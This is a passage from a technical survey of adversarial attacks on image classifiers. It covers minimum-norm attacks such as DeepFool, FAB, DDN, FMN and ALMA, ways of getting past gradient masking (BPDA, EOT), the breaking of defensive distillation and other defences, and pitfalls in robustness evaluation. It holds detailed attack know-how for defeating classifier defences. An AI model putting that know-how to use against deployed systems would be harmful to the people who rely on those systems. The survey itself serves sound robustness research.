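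Yu and colleagues tested it on networks from three training methods. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the figures for networks without dummy classes taken from Wang and colleagues:

| Training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, new loss, 100 iterations | Dummy classes, new loss, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
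| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

Against the first network with dummy classes, the new loss beat AutoAttack's final result after three iterations. The ordinary logit difference did worst, at 73.03%, compared with 62.71% for PGD with cross-entropy. The logit difference puts all its weight on the highest other logit, which here is often the dummy of the correct class.

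All three networks with dummy classes were 7 to 17 points less robust than the networks without them. Wang and colleagues had reported an improvement for each.

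## Minimum-norm attacks without a penalty search

The attacks of Szegedy and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner solve a separate optimisation problem for each trial value of the weight c and discard most of the results. Later minimum-norm attacks avoid this search by moving directly towards an estimate of the decision boundary, or by adjusting the perturbation's size or c itself as they run.

### DeepFool

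DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, starts from a case with an exact answer. For a linear two-class model, the shortest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ = −m(x)·∇m / ‖∇m‖₂²

A network isn't linear, so DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the margin and its gradient at the new image, and repeats until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary of each wrong class k as

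(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖₂

and steps to the nearest one, which requires a gradient for every class. The steps often end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. Fewer than three iterations were usually enough.

DeepFool uses Newton's method to find a point where the margin is zero, though not necessarily the nearest one. Each step is the shortest route from the current image, but several steps together don't generally make the shortest route from the original. The algorithm has no step that moves the image back towards the original, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the smallest perturbation.

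DeepFool also ignores the box constraint, so its first step in the two-pixel example ends at (−0.1, 0.5). Clipping moves this point to (0, 0.5), where the attack fails. Software that clips after every step can continue from there, but most of each new step goes into darkening a pixel that is already black, so the margin falls by only a fifth each time, from 0.2 to 0.16 and then to 0.128.

Even so, DeepFool measured distances much better than the one-step FGSM, and the difference could change a conclusion about robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM's adversarial examples and tracked its robustness with both attacks. FGSM's measurements overstated the effect of the training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data.

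### FAB: projecting onto the boundary and the box together

Croce and Hein's FAB ("fast adaptive boundary") uses the same linear model of the network but looks for the nearest point on the linearised boundary that is also inside the box. For L2, this point has the form clip(x − t∇m), where t is just large enough to bring the linear margin to zero. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel reaches 0 at t = 0.05 and stays there. The second keeps changing until t = 0.3, which gives the projection (0, 0.3), the nearest valid adversarial example. Finding t mainly requires sorting the pixels by the value of t at which they reach their bounds. If no valid image reaches the linearised boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to that boundary.

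As *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes it, each iteration has four steps:

1. Linearise the boundary with each wrong class and choose the nearest.
2. Project both the current image and the original image onto it, within the box.
3. Lengthen both moves by 5% to help cross the true boundary, and average the two results. The one that started from the original gets a weight of at most 0.1.
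4. If the new image is misclassified, record it and move a tenth of the way back to the original.

Steps 3 and 4 keep the search close to the original image, which DeepFool does not do. The 5% and 0.1 are the settings for MNIST and CIFAR-10. After the last iteration, FAB interpolates three times between the best adversarial example and the original to get closer to the boundary.

In the two-pixel example, the extra 5% takes the first iteration to (0, 0.285), at a distance of 0.330. The move back gives (0.01, 0.317), which the model classifies correctly. The second iteration finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.318, compared with the true minimum of 0.316.

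FAB has no step size to tune. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because the margin and its gradient scale by the same factor. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy, while FAB left 0.3%.

In their own tests, Croce and Hein compared FAB with up to 40 rounds of 10,000 iterations of Carlini and Wagner's attack on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. They ran FAB for 100 iterations from each of 100 starting points. On five of the networks, FAB's mean L2 distance was equal to that of Carlini and Wagner's attack or up to 5% smaller. On the sixth, an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ attacks, FAB's mean was 1.12 and Carlini and Wagner's was 1.76. At an L2 budget of 2 on that network, Carlini and Wagner's attack left 64.4% of images correctly classified, a single run of FAB left 15.6%, and 100 runs left 0.2%.

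On CIFAR-10, the 100 runs took 12,093 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 3,691 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, though ten runs took only 1,209. Croce and Hein count three passes per iteration, two forward and one backward. In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) count one backward pass per class, which makes 12 passes per iteration with ten classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein offer a version that linearises only the boundary with one chosen class.

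### DDN: separating direction from norm

Rony and colleagues avoided the weight c by treating the perturbation's direction and its length separately. Their attack, DDN (for "decoupled direction and norm"), uses the gradient to choose the direction, and a simple rule to set the length ε:

1. Add a step of size α along the normalised gradient of cross-entropy to the current perturbation.
2. If the current image is already adversarial, multiply ε by 0.95. Otherwise multiply it by 1.05.
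3. Rescale the new perturbation to length ε, then clip the image to the box.

The attack returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it finds across all iterations. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but this is not a problem here because the loss is not traded off against a distance term.

Near the boundary, ε alternates between growing and shrinking by 5%. Since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, each pair of changes shortens the perturbation by 0.25%, so the search is finer than the 5% steps suggest. The 5% factor also suits a run of 100 iterations, because 100 cuts of 5% reduce a length of 1 to about 0.006. For a single pixel, that is 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly small enough for the attack to find a one-step change after rounding.

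DDN rescales the perturbation before clipping, the same order that made PGD stall in the two-pixel example with an L2 budget of 0.32. The order is less harmful in DDN because ε can keep growing. With a step size of 0.1, ε has to grow to about 0.342 before the clipped image reaches (0, 0.3). DDN measures the perturbation after clipping, so it still records the correct distance, 0.316.

The table shows Rony and colleagues' own comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which ran nine rounds of up to 10,000 iterations. The networks had ordinary training, the attacks were untargeted, and the times are for 1,000 images:

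| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner: mean L2 | Time | DDN, 100 iterations: mean L2 | Time | DDN, 1,000 iterations: mean L2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 857 s | 1.456 | 1.5 s | 1.424 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 1,793 s | 0.150 | 4.7 s | 0.148 | 48 s |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 127,756 s | 0.383 | 594 s | 0.362 | 5,934 s |

Both attacks always succeeded, except that DDN with 100 iterations failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images. DDN came within 5% of the longer attack on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets.

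However, neither attack reliably finds the minimum. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the mean distance was 2.08 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.84 for DDN with 1,000 iterations. When Rony and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that these two attacks or DeepFool found for each image, the mean fell to 1.69.

### FMN: adapting the budget in any norm

Always rescaling to length ε works for L2 but limits the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues therefore treat ε as an upper limit in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). Their attack, FMN, takes a PGD step that lowers the margin, projects the perturbation onto the ball of radius ε only if it is outside, and then clips the perturbed image to the box. For L0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest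 to zero.

FMN updates ε before each step according to one of three rules:

- **No adversarial example found yet:** set ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m/‖∇m‖_q, the perturbation's current size plus the estimated distance to the boundary. Here ‖·‖_q is the dual norm.
- **Current image correctly classified, but an earlier one was adversarial:** multiply ε by 1 + γ.
- **Current image adversarial:** multiply ε by 1 − γ, or use the smallest adversarial distance so far if that is lower.

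DDN keeps γ fixed, but FMN reduces it along a cosine curve during the run, so the oscillation around the boundary shrinks. FMN reduces its step size in the same way. It can also start from an image of another class, after a ten-step search for the boundary between that image and the original.

The distance estimate in the first rule ignores the box, so in the two-pixel example FMN never succeeds if it starts from the original image. Once the first pixel is black, the estimate still includes the effect of darkening it further, so ε is too small and the projection undoes part of each step. With small steps, the margin settles at about half the step size and never reaches zero. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with ε = ∞. In the example, one unlimited step of size 1 followed by clipping gives (0, 0.153), which is already adversarial, and the attack can reduce ε from there. Starting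 from an adversarial image also avoids the problem.

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN against Carlini and Wagner's attack with about 1,000 forward passes per run. They ran each attack on each image with 10 to 16 different settings or starting points and kept the best result. These are their own figures for untargeted L2 attacks. The last two columns give the number of forward passes needed to get within 10% of the final distance:

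| Network | Carlini and Wagner: median L2 | FMN: median L2 | Carlini and Wagner: passes | FMN: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 1.49 | 1.41 | 110 | 16 |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 4.22 | 1.23 | 799 | 94 |
| MNIST, L2 adversarial training | 2.78 | 2.50 | 335 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 0.67 | 0.61 | 67 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 adversarial training | 0.91 | 0.91 | 33 | 7 |

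On the first CIFAR-10 network, each pass took 24.9 milliseconds for FMN and 25.9 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. When Pintor and colleagues used the same settings for every image, the median distances on that network rose to 0.67 for FMN and 0.86 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But 1,000 passes is very few for an attack that must also search for c, and the results don't show how the two attacks would compare with more passes.

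FMN's parts are easy to replace. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) keeps the rules for ε but uses an automatic search to choose the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for each network.

### The penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier

Other attacks keep the weight but find its value during the run. They rely on a standard result about constrained problems. Lagrange's method combines the distance and the misclassification constraint into one function:

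‖δ‖₂² + λ·m(x + δ)

At the solution, the gradients of the two terms cancel for every pixel that is not at a bound. In the two-pixel example, the solution is (0, 0.3) and only the second pixel is free. For that pixel, the distance term has a slope of 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6 and the margin has a slope of 1, so the Lagrange multiplier λ is 0.6. This equals the smallest penalty weight c that reached the boundary, so searching over c is a slow way to find λ.

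No single c works for every image because the multiplier λ varies between images. For a linear model without a box constraint, λ is twice the distance to the boundary divided by ‖∇m‖₂, so it is larger for images further from the boundary. Multiplying the logits by 100 divides λ by 100.

An augmented Lagrangian method finds λ by correcting it according to how far the constraint is from being satisfied. In its simplest form, it minimises

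‖δ‖₂² + μ·m + ½ρm²

for a trial multiplier μ and a fixed ρ, then adds ρm to μ. With μ = 0.4 and ρ = 2, the minimum in the two-pixel example has a margin of 0.05, so μ rises to 0.5. The next rounds give 0.55 and 0.575, and the error halves each time. Unlike bisection, this uses the size of the remaining margin as well as whether the attack succeeded.

### PDPGD and ALMA

Matyasko and Chau describe the problem as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of its size and a misclassification term, log(1 + e^m), while the other sets the weights, which add to 1. The second player shifts weight to the misclassification term while the image is still correctly classified, and back to the size term once the image is adversarial. Multiplicative updates keep the weights positive. Both players move in every iteration, so a run takes about as much computation as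 one run of PGD.

The two players optimise slightly different functions. The first needs a smooth loss to compute a gradient, but the second can use the model's actual prediction. The weights therefore depend on whether the input is actually misclassified, but the theoretical guarantees about the game's outcome are weaker.

For norms with kinks, their PDPGD attack ("primal-dual proximal gradient descent") leaves the norm out of the gradient. It takes a gradient step on the misclassification term alone and then applies a proximal operator, which shrinks the perturbation in a way that suits the norm. The table applies each operator with a strength of 0.1 to changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05:

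| Norm | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | removes every change smaller than √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.447 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| L1 | reduces every change by 0.1, stopping at zero | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| L2 | shortens the whole perturbation by 0.1 | 0.415, 0.249, 0.041 |
| L∞ | takes a total of 0.1 off the largest changes | 0.4, 0.3, 0.05 |

In Matyasko and Chau's tests on the L∞-trained MNIST network, their L2 attack with ten restarts of 500 iterations found a mean distance of 1.11, compared with 2.08 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Croce and Hein had got 1.76 from Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same network, using another implementation and up to 40 rounds of search, where Matyasko and Chau used nine. A new method's reported advantage therefore depends partly on how well its authors ran the older method they compared it with.

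Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, found that the textbook augmented Lagrangian method was too slow, because it nearly solves a full problem before each correction of μ. Their attack, ALMA, corrects μ after every gradient step. It measures the constraint by d, the negative of the DLR loss, and adds a penalty function P(d) to the distance. The new μ is the slope of P at the current d:

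μ + 2μρd + ½ρ²d² if d ≥ 0, and μ/(1 − ρd)² if d < 0

At the boundary, where d = 0, the slope is μ, so the multiplier stays the same. With μ = ρ = 1, the multiplier becomes 2.125 at d = 0.5 and 0.444 at d = −0.5.

Such large changes after every step make the attack unstable, so ALMA averages them. In runs of 1,000 iterations, each new μ is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the slope. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten iterations, ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and d has fallen by less than 5%.

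Since ALMA needs only the gradient of the distance, it also works with measures that have no simple projection, such as the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000 and LPIPS, which compares images by their features in a neural network. On CIFAR-10, the median L2 distance (geometric mean over three networks) was 0.38 for 1,000 iterations of ALMA and 0.40 for nine rounds of up to 10,000 iterations of Carlini and Wagner's attack. A penalty search found smaller LPIPS distances than ALMA on CIFAR-10, 0.0047 against 0.0060, but took almost seven times as many passes.

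### Smoothing the count of changed pixels

The L0 norm is especially hard for gradient methods to minimise. It counts the input values an attack changes, so shrinking a change doesn't lower the norm until the change reaches zero. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. PDPGD and FMN set small changes to zero. *σ-zero* (2024) instead replaces the count with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can lower.

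One function that behaves this way is δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), summed over the pixels. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, a change of 0.05 as 0.71 and a change of 0.005 as 0.02. A smaller σ approximates the number of changed pixels more closely but makes the function almost flat for larger changes.

The attack replaces the weight c by alternating between two objectives. It lowers the misclassification loss until it finds an adversarial example, then lowers the approximate count. If the image becomes correctly classified again, the attack goes back to lowering the loss.

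### Searching over ε with a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack can also find minimum distances if the attacker bisects over ε, starting with a budget large enough to succeed. Narrowing an interval of width 2.56 to 0.01 takes eight complete runs of the attack.

Rony, Granger and colleagues did this with the targeted version of Auto-PGD, to a precision of 0.01 in L2. The table compares it with 1,000 iterations of ALMA, again using geometric means over several networks:

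| Dataset | Auto-PGD with bisection: median L2 | Queries per image | ALMA: median L2 | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.52 | 24,500 | 1.61 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 10,700 | 0.38 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | 0.34 | 12,200 | 0.35 | 2,000 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, bisection gave about the same distances as ALMA but needed five to six times as many queries. On MNIST, it did slightly better than ALMA on two of the four networks but much worse overall.

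Bisection assumes that an attack which fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one. This is true of a perfect attack, but a real one can fail by chance, and the search then permanently rules out all smaller budgets. Any systematic weakness in the attack also affects the result. In the two-pixel example, PGD with a step size of 0.1, projecting onto the ball and then clipping, succeeds only for budgets above about 0.342. Bisection would give that figure as the distance, unless the attacker measured the size of the final perturbation instead.

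An evaluator who needs robust accuracy at only a few budgets can skip the bisection and run the attack at each budget. Croce and Hein's PGD runs on CIFAR-10, with 100 restarts at each of five budgets, took 31,900 seconds per 1,000 images for either L∞ or L2. FAB covered all five budgets in 12,093 seconds. They could have shortened the PGD runs by skipping images already broken at a smaller budget.

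The extra work at each budget can still produce a stronger attack. On a subset of ImageNet, with ten restarts for both attacks, the average L2 robust accuracy over three networks and five budgets was 31.75% under PGD and 33.24% under FAB. For L∞, the averages were 26.91% and 27.83%.

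## When the optimiser fails and the model looks robust

Attacks often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks designed to get around the masking cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, and to 55% for the other. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences without masking, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

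### How a defence masks its gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds both pixels to the nearest tenth before passing them to the two-pixel classifier. A tiny change to either pixel then leaves the margin unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves.

Athalye and colleagues address this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack applies the rounding when it computes the margin but ignores it when it computes the gradient. This restores the gradient of (2, 1), and with an L∞ budget of 0.4 the attack reaches (0, 0.2), where the margin is −0.1. They also tried the simpler method of ignoring the non-differentiable step in both computations, but this made the attack far weaker against one defence and useless against another.

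Defences that randomise the network or its input produce stochastic gradients. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws. If the noise in a pixel's gradient is normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times the true value, one draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 2,000 draws gives the right sign more than 99.99% of the time, but each step then takes 4,000 queries instead of two.

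Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network many times, using each output as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all these passes, so fifty passes with a derivative of 0.5 each give a product of about 10⁻¹⁵. If the defence works by moving the image into some set of "clean" images, the attacker can search that set directly by substituting x = h(z) and optimising over z, where h is chosen so that the defence leaves every image h(z) unchanged.

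Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, which may not catch every case:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, although it could replace any image with one from another class.

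Masking still distorts evaluations. The survey *Auto-ART* (2026) describes masking triggered by certain settings in networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. It also describes wrong gradients in tests of defences that clean the image with a diffusion model.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016. The method trains a teacher network, dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. It then trains a second network of the same design on the teacher's output probabilities, again dividing by T. This second network is the finished classifier, and it is used without the division.

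Distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The effect grew with the temperature, T. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 24% of the time at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner found that the attacks had failed for numerical reasons. Because the distilled network's logits were divided by T during training, it had learned logits about T times as large to give confident answers. At T = 100, the sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. When the division was removed at test time, the gradient of cross-entropy almost always rounded to zero, as it can for any network with very large logits, and L-BFGS stopped without making progress.

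Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which compares logits, succeeded on every image in L0, L2 and L∞. Across MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and average L2 distance was −0.05. They concluded that distillation added almost no robustness. Their CIFAR-10 results support this less clearly, because distillation raised the average L2 distance for a random target from 0.33 to 0.60, whereas on MNIST it rose only from 1.76 to 2.2.

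Dividing the logits by T again also makes cross-entropy usable for L-BFGS. FGSM still failed after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by giving the distilled network adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence.

### Six causes and their signs

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed automatic checks for six causes of a failed attack:

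| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered or vanished gradient | The gradient is exactly zero, or the software cannot compute it | BPDA, or a loss computed from the logits |
| Random or very noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | EOT |
| Code that returns the last point | The model classifies the final image correctly but misclassified an earlier one | Return the best point |
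| Too few steps, or steps too short | The best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last 10 iterations | More iterations or a larger step |
| Attack on a simplified copy of the defence | The image fools the copy but not the real model | Attack the whole defence |
| Search stuck in a flat region | An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails | Change the loss |

The evaluator repairs the gradients before running the full attack, because more iterations won't help if the gradients are useless. Checking for missing gradients, noisy gradients and flat regions takes only about ten images.

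An attack that returns its last point can discard an adversarial example it found earlier. Suppose a one-pixel loss peaks at δ = 0.06 and the model is wrong anywhere within 0.05 of the peak. Sign steps of 0.1 from the original image alternate between 0.1, where the model is wrong, and 0, where it is right. The attack therefore returns an adversarial example after 51 iterations but the original image after 50. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

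A poor starting point can put the search in a flat region. Pintor and colleagues recommend changing the loss, but admit that this is hard to automate. Changing the starting point is easier. The search can begin at a random point in the ball or, with FMN, at an image of another class. If different starting points give different results for the same image, a single run isn't enough to judge robustness.

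Passing all six checks does not prove that a model is robust, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-pixel example with an L2 budget of 0.32, PGD that projects onto the ball and then clips stalls at a margin of 0.025, although a valid adversarial example exists. None of the checks would detect this failure, because the gradient is steady and nonzero, the loss has stopped changing, no earlier point was adversarial, and an unlimited attack succeeds.

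### Seven defences re-evaluated

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks. The table gives robust accuracies, with Auto-PGD for comparison:

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | Repaired attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient rounds to zero | 95% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
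| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradient | 67% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradient | 32% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Turning a weakness into a strength" | Steps too short | 77% | 1% | 3% | 68% |
| JPEG compression | Attack left out the compression | 74% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps too short | 75% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

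The appendix to *Indicators of Attack Failure* gives the original settings, which explain some of the failures. The attack on the ensemble defence took only ten PGD steps of 0.003. These add up to 0.03, less than the budget of 0.031, so a pixel starting at its original value couldn't reach the edge of its allowed range.

The original attacks on "Turning a weakness into a strength" and deep neural rejection, which both try to detect adversarial examples, used PGD without taking the sign of the gradient, so the length of each step depended on the gradient's size. With α = 0.01 and a gradient of 0.001, 50 steps would move a pixel by only 0.0005.

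JPEG compression has no usable derivative, so the original evaluation of it as a defence used DeepFool on the network alone. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, and its images often failed to fool the network once the compression was added. The repaired attack used BPDA to approximate the derivative of the compression, and it maximised the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

For the random transformations, the model misclassified 33% of the images before the end of the run, about as many as the original evaluation counted as robust. Some of these errors may have been due to chance, because a randomised model can misclassify an image once and classify it correctly the next time.

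The distillation result is harder to interpret because the paper gives the MNIST budget as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey. Carlini and Wagner's result does not depend on this budget.

Auto-PGD's adaptive step size was enough to break the ensemble defence, but neither of its losses (cross-entropy and DLR) worked on every defence. Against deep neural rejection, DLR did worse than cross-entropy because the model's scores became nearly equal far from the training images, which made DLR's denominator almost zero.

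Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six other published defences. Against each, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images tested, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the optimiser can get stuck on such networks, but they don't show how many adversarial examples it missed within the actual budget of 8/255.

### Networks trained by reinforcement learning

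In June 2026, Zou, Singelée and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, reported on image classifiers trained by trial and error. During training, the network draws a class at random, using its own probabilities half the time and equal probabilities otherwise. Training reinforces the choice only if it is correct. These are the accuracies of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

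| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, L2, ε = 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |

Reinforcement learning's advantage was 51 points under L2 PGD but only 1.3 points under Auto-PGD. But the two attacks probably had different perturbation limits. Zou and colleagues give a budget of 7 for the Auto-PGD runs without naming a norm, and the ordinary network kept more accuracy under Auto-PGD than under L2 PGD, even though L2 PGD should be the weaker attack. Plain PGD with an L∞ budget also reduced the advantage, to 2.4 points, so the drop does not depend on Auto-PGD's adaptive step size.

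The network shows signs of masking. Raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 5 reduced its accuracy under PGD only from 71% to 61%. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary network reduced this network's accuracy to 8.29%, far lower than the direct L2 attack did. Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning leaves the adversarial examples in place and makes them harder for gradient methods to find.

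They traced the difficulty partly to unstable gradient directions. The cosine similarity between gradients at successive PGD steps was about 0.8 in the ordinary network and about −0.2 in the one that looked robust. At those angles, two steps of length 0.3 move the image a net distance of 0.57 in the ordinary network but only 0.38 in the other.

The L2 attack seems to have been weak against ordinary networks as well. A budget of 7 is 14 times the usual 0.5, enough to change every pixel by about 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly. A larger network, ResNet-18, still kept 46.08% accuracy with no defence. Zou and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but a failing optimiser is the more likely explanation, because Rony and colleagues had fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of about 0.15.

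Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more convincing gain. The combination kept 30.88% accuracy against adversarial examples made for the ordinary network, compared with 9.53% for adversarial training alone. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the figures were 36.27% and 24.87%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, however, adversarial training alone did slightly better under Auto-PGD, with 19.02% accuracy compared with 17.95% for the combination.

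### Overfitting to a one-step attack

Fast adversarial training, which uses a single FGSM step per image, can produce a network that resists FGSM but few other attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues describe accuracy under PGD dropping to nearly zero, often within one pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images.

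This failure can happen because FGSM always moves the image by the same amount, so training lowers the loss at the end of the step but not necessarily along the way. Suppose the margin along the step is m(t) = 1 − 6t(1 − t), where t = 0 is the original image and t = 1 is the FGSM image. The margin is 1 at both ends but negative from t = 0.21 to t = 0.79. FGSM misses the misclassified stretch, while PGD with a step size of ε/4 reaches it on the first iteration.

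Teymourian and colleagues tested a network trained with a budget of 8/255 and found that its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a budget of 2/255 but was high at 6/255. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, so testing at several budgets exposes the attack's failure.

They also propose using the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the FGSM step as an early warning. It is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear along the step. Like SORA's step size, it takes almost no extra computation. In one run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

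Adding random noise before the step can prevent the collapse, but this works less well at larger budgets. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, instead change the norm. In their tests on CIFAR-10, one-step training collapsed with an L∞ budget of 8/255 but remained stable with an L2 budget of 32/255. They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, because the sign step moves every pixel equally. Their measure of concentration is the participation ratio,

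PR = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²

which is roughly the number of pixels that matter to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the L2 and L∞ steps is √(PR/d). For the gradient (2, 1), PR is 1.8 and the cosine is 0.95. If only 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image mattered, the cosine would be 0.18, so the sign step would be almost at right angles to the gradient. Their method therefore chooses a norm between L2 and L∞, closer to L2 when the gradient is concentrated.

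When they compared norms, they also changed the size of the perturbation. An L∞ step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.74, almost 14 times the L2 budget they used. The smaller L2 perturbations may explain some of the stability.

### Recording the whole path of an attack

Robust accuracy depends only on whether an attack succeeds. In an August 2026 study, Durgule recorded every step of PGD to find out whether the path also indicates how robust a network is. The study was small, with a single design of two convolutional layers and one dataset, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. The table gives accuracies under 20-step PGD with three restarts:

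| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then analysed the paths for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although the networks' robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. But these curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies differed by only 2.3 points, so their similarity is unsurprising.

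The three networks differed most clearly in the number of steps before the first misclassification. The ordinary network usually misclassified an image at the first step, while the network trained at ε = 0.1 did so at widely varying steps. The network trained at ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. This measure overlaps with robust accuracy, however, because an image that is never misclassified during the run counts as robust.

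Durgule also describes the networks' gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, as similar in the abstract. But in the detailed results, alignment early in the attack averages 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The network with less consistent gradients had higher robust accuracy. Either a robust network can have unstable gradients, or PGD partly failed on this one. Durgule did not run a stronger attack that could show which explanation is right.

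## Comparing attacks and studies on equal terms

If one study reports 53% robust accuracy for a defence and another reports 50% for a rival, the first defence may be better, or the first study may have used a less effective attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons such figures often can't be compared. Studies choose different networks and measures, software libraries contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and some attacks get far more computation than others.

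Fixed-budget studies usually report the success rate at one ε, while minimum-norm studies usually report a mean or median distance. A median L2 distance of 0.6 means that half the attacks succeed at a budget of 0.6, but it doesn't determine how many succeed at the usual budget of 0.5.

### What has to match

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if both studies used the same norm, ε, objective, step rule, attack code and test images, and the same number of restarts and queries. A mismatch in just one of these can change robust accuracy by more than the difference between two defences. In Croce and Hein's tests, changing only the step size of PGD changed one network's robust accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, and changing only the loss changed another's by about 39.

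Other mismatches are harmless. Some authors use ε = 0.031 and others use 8/255, but these differ by less than a tenth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

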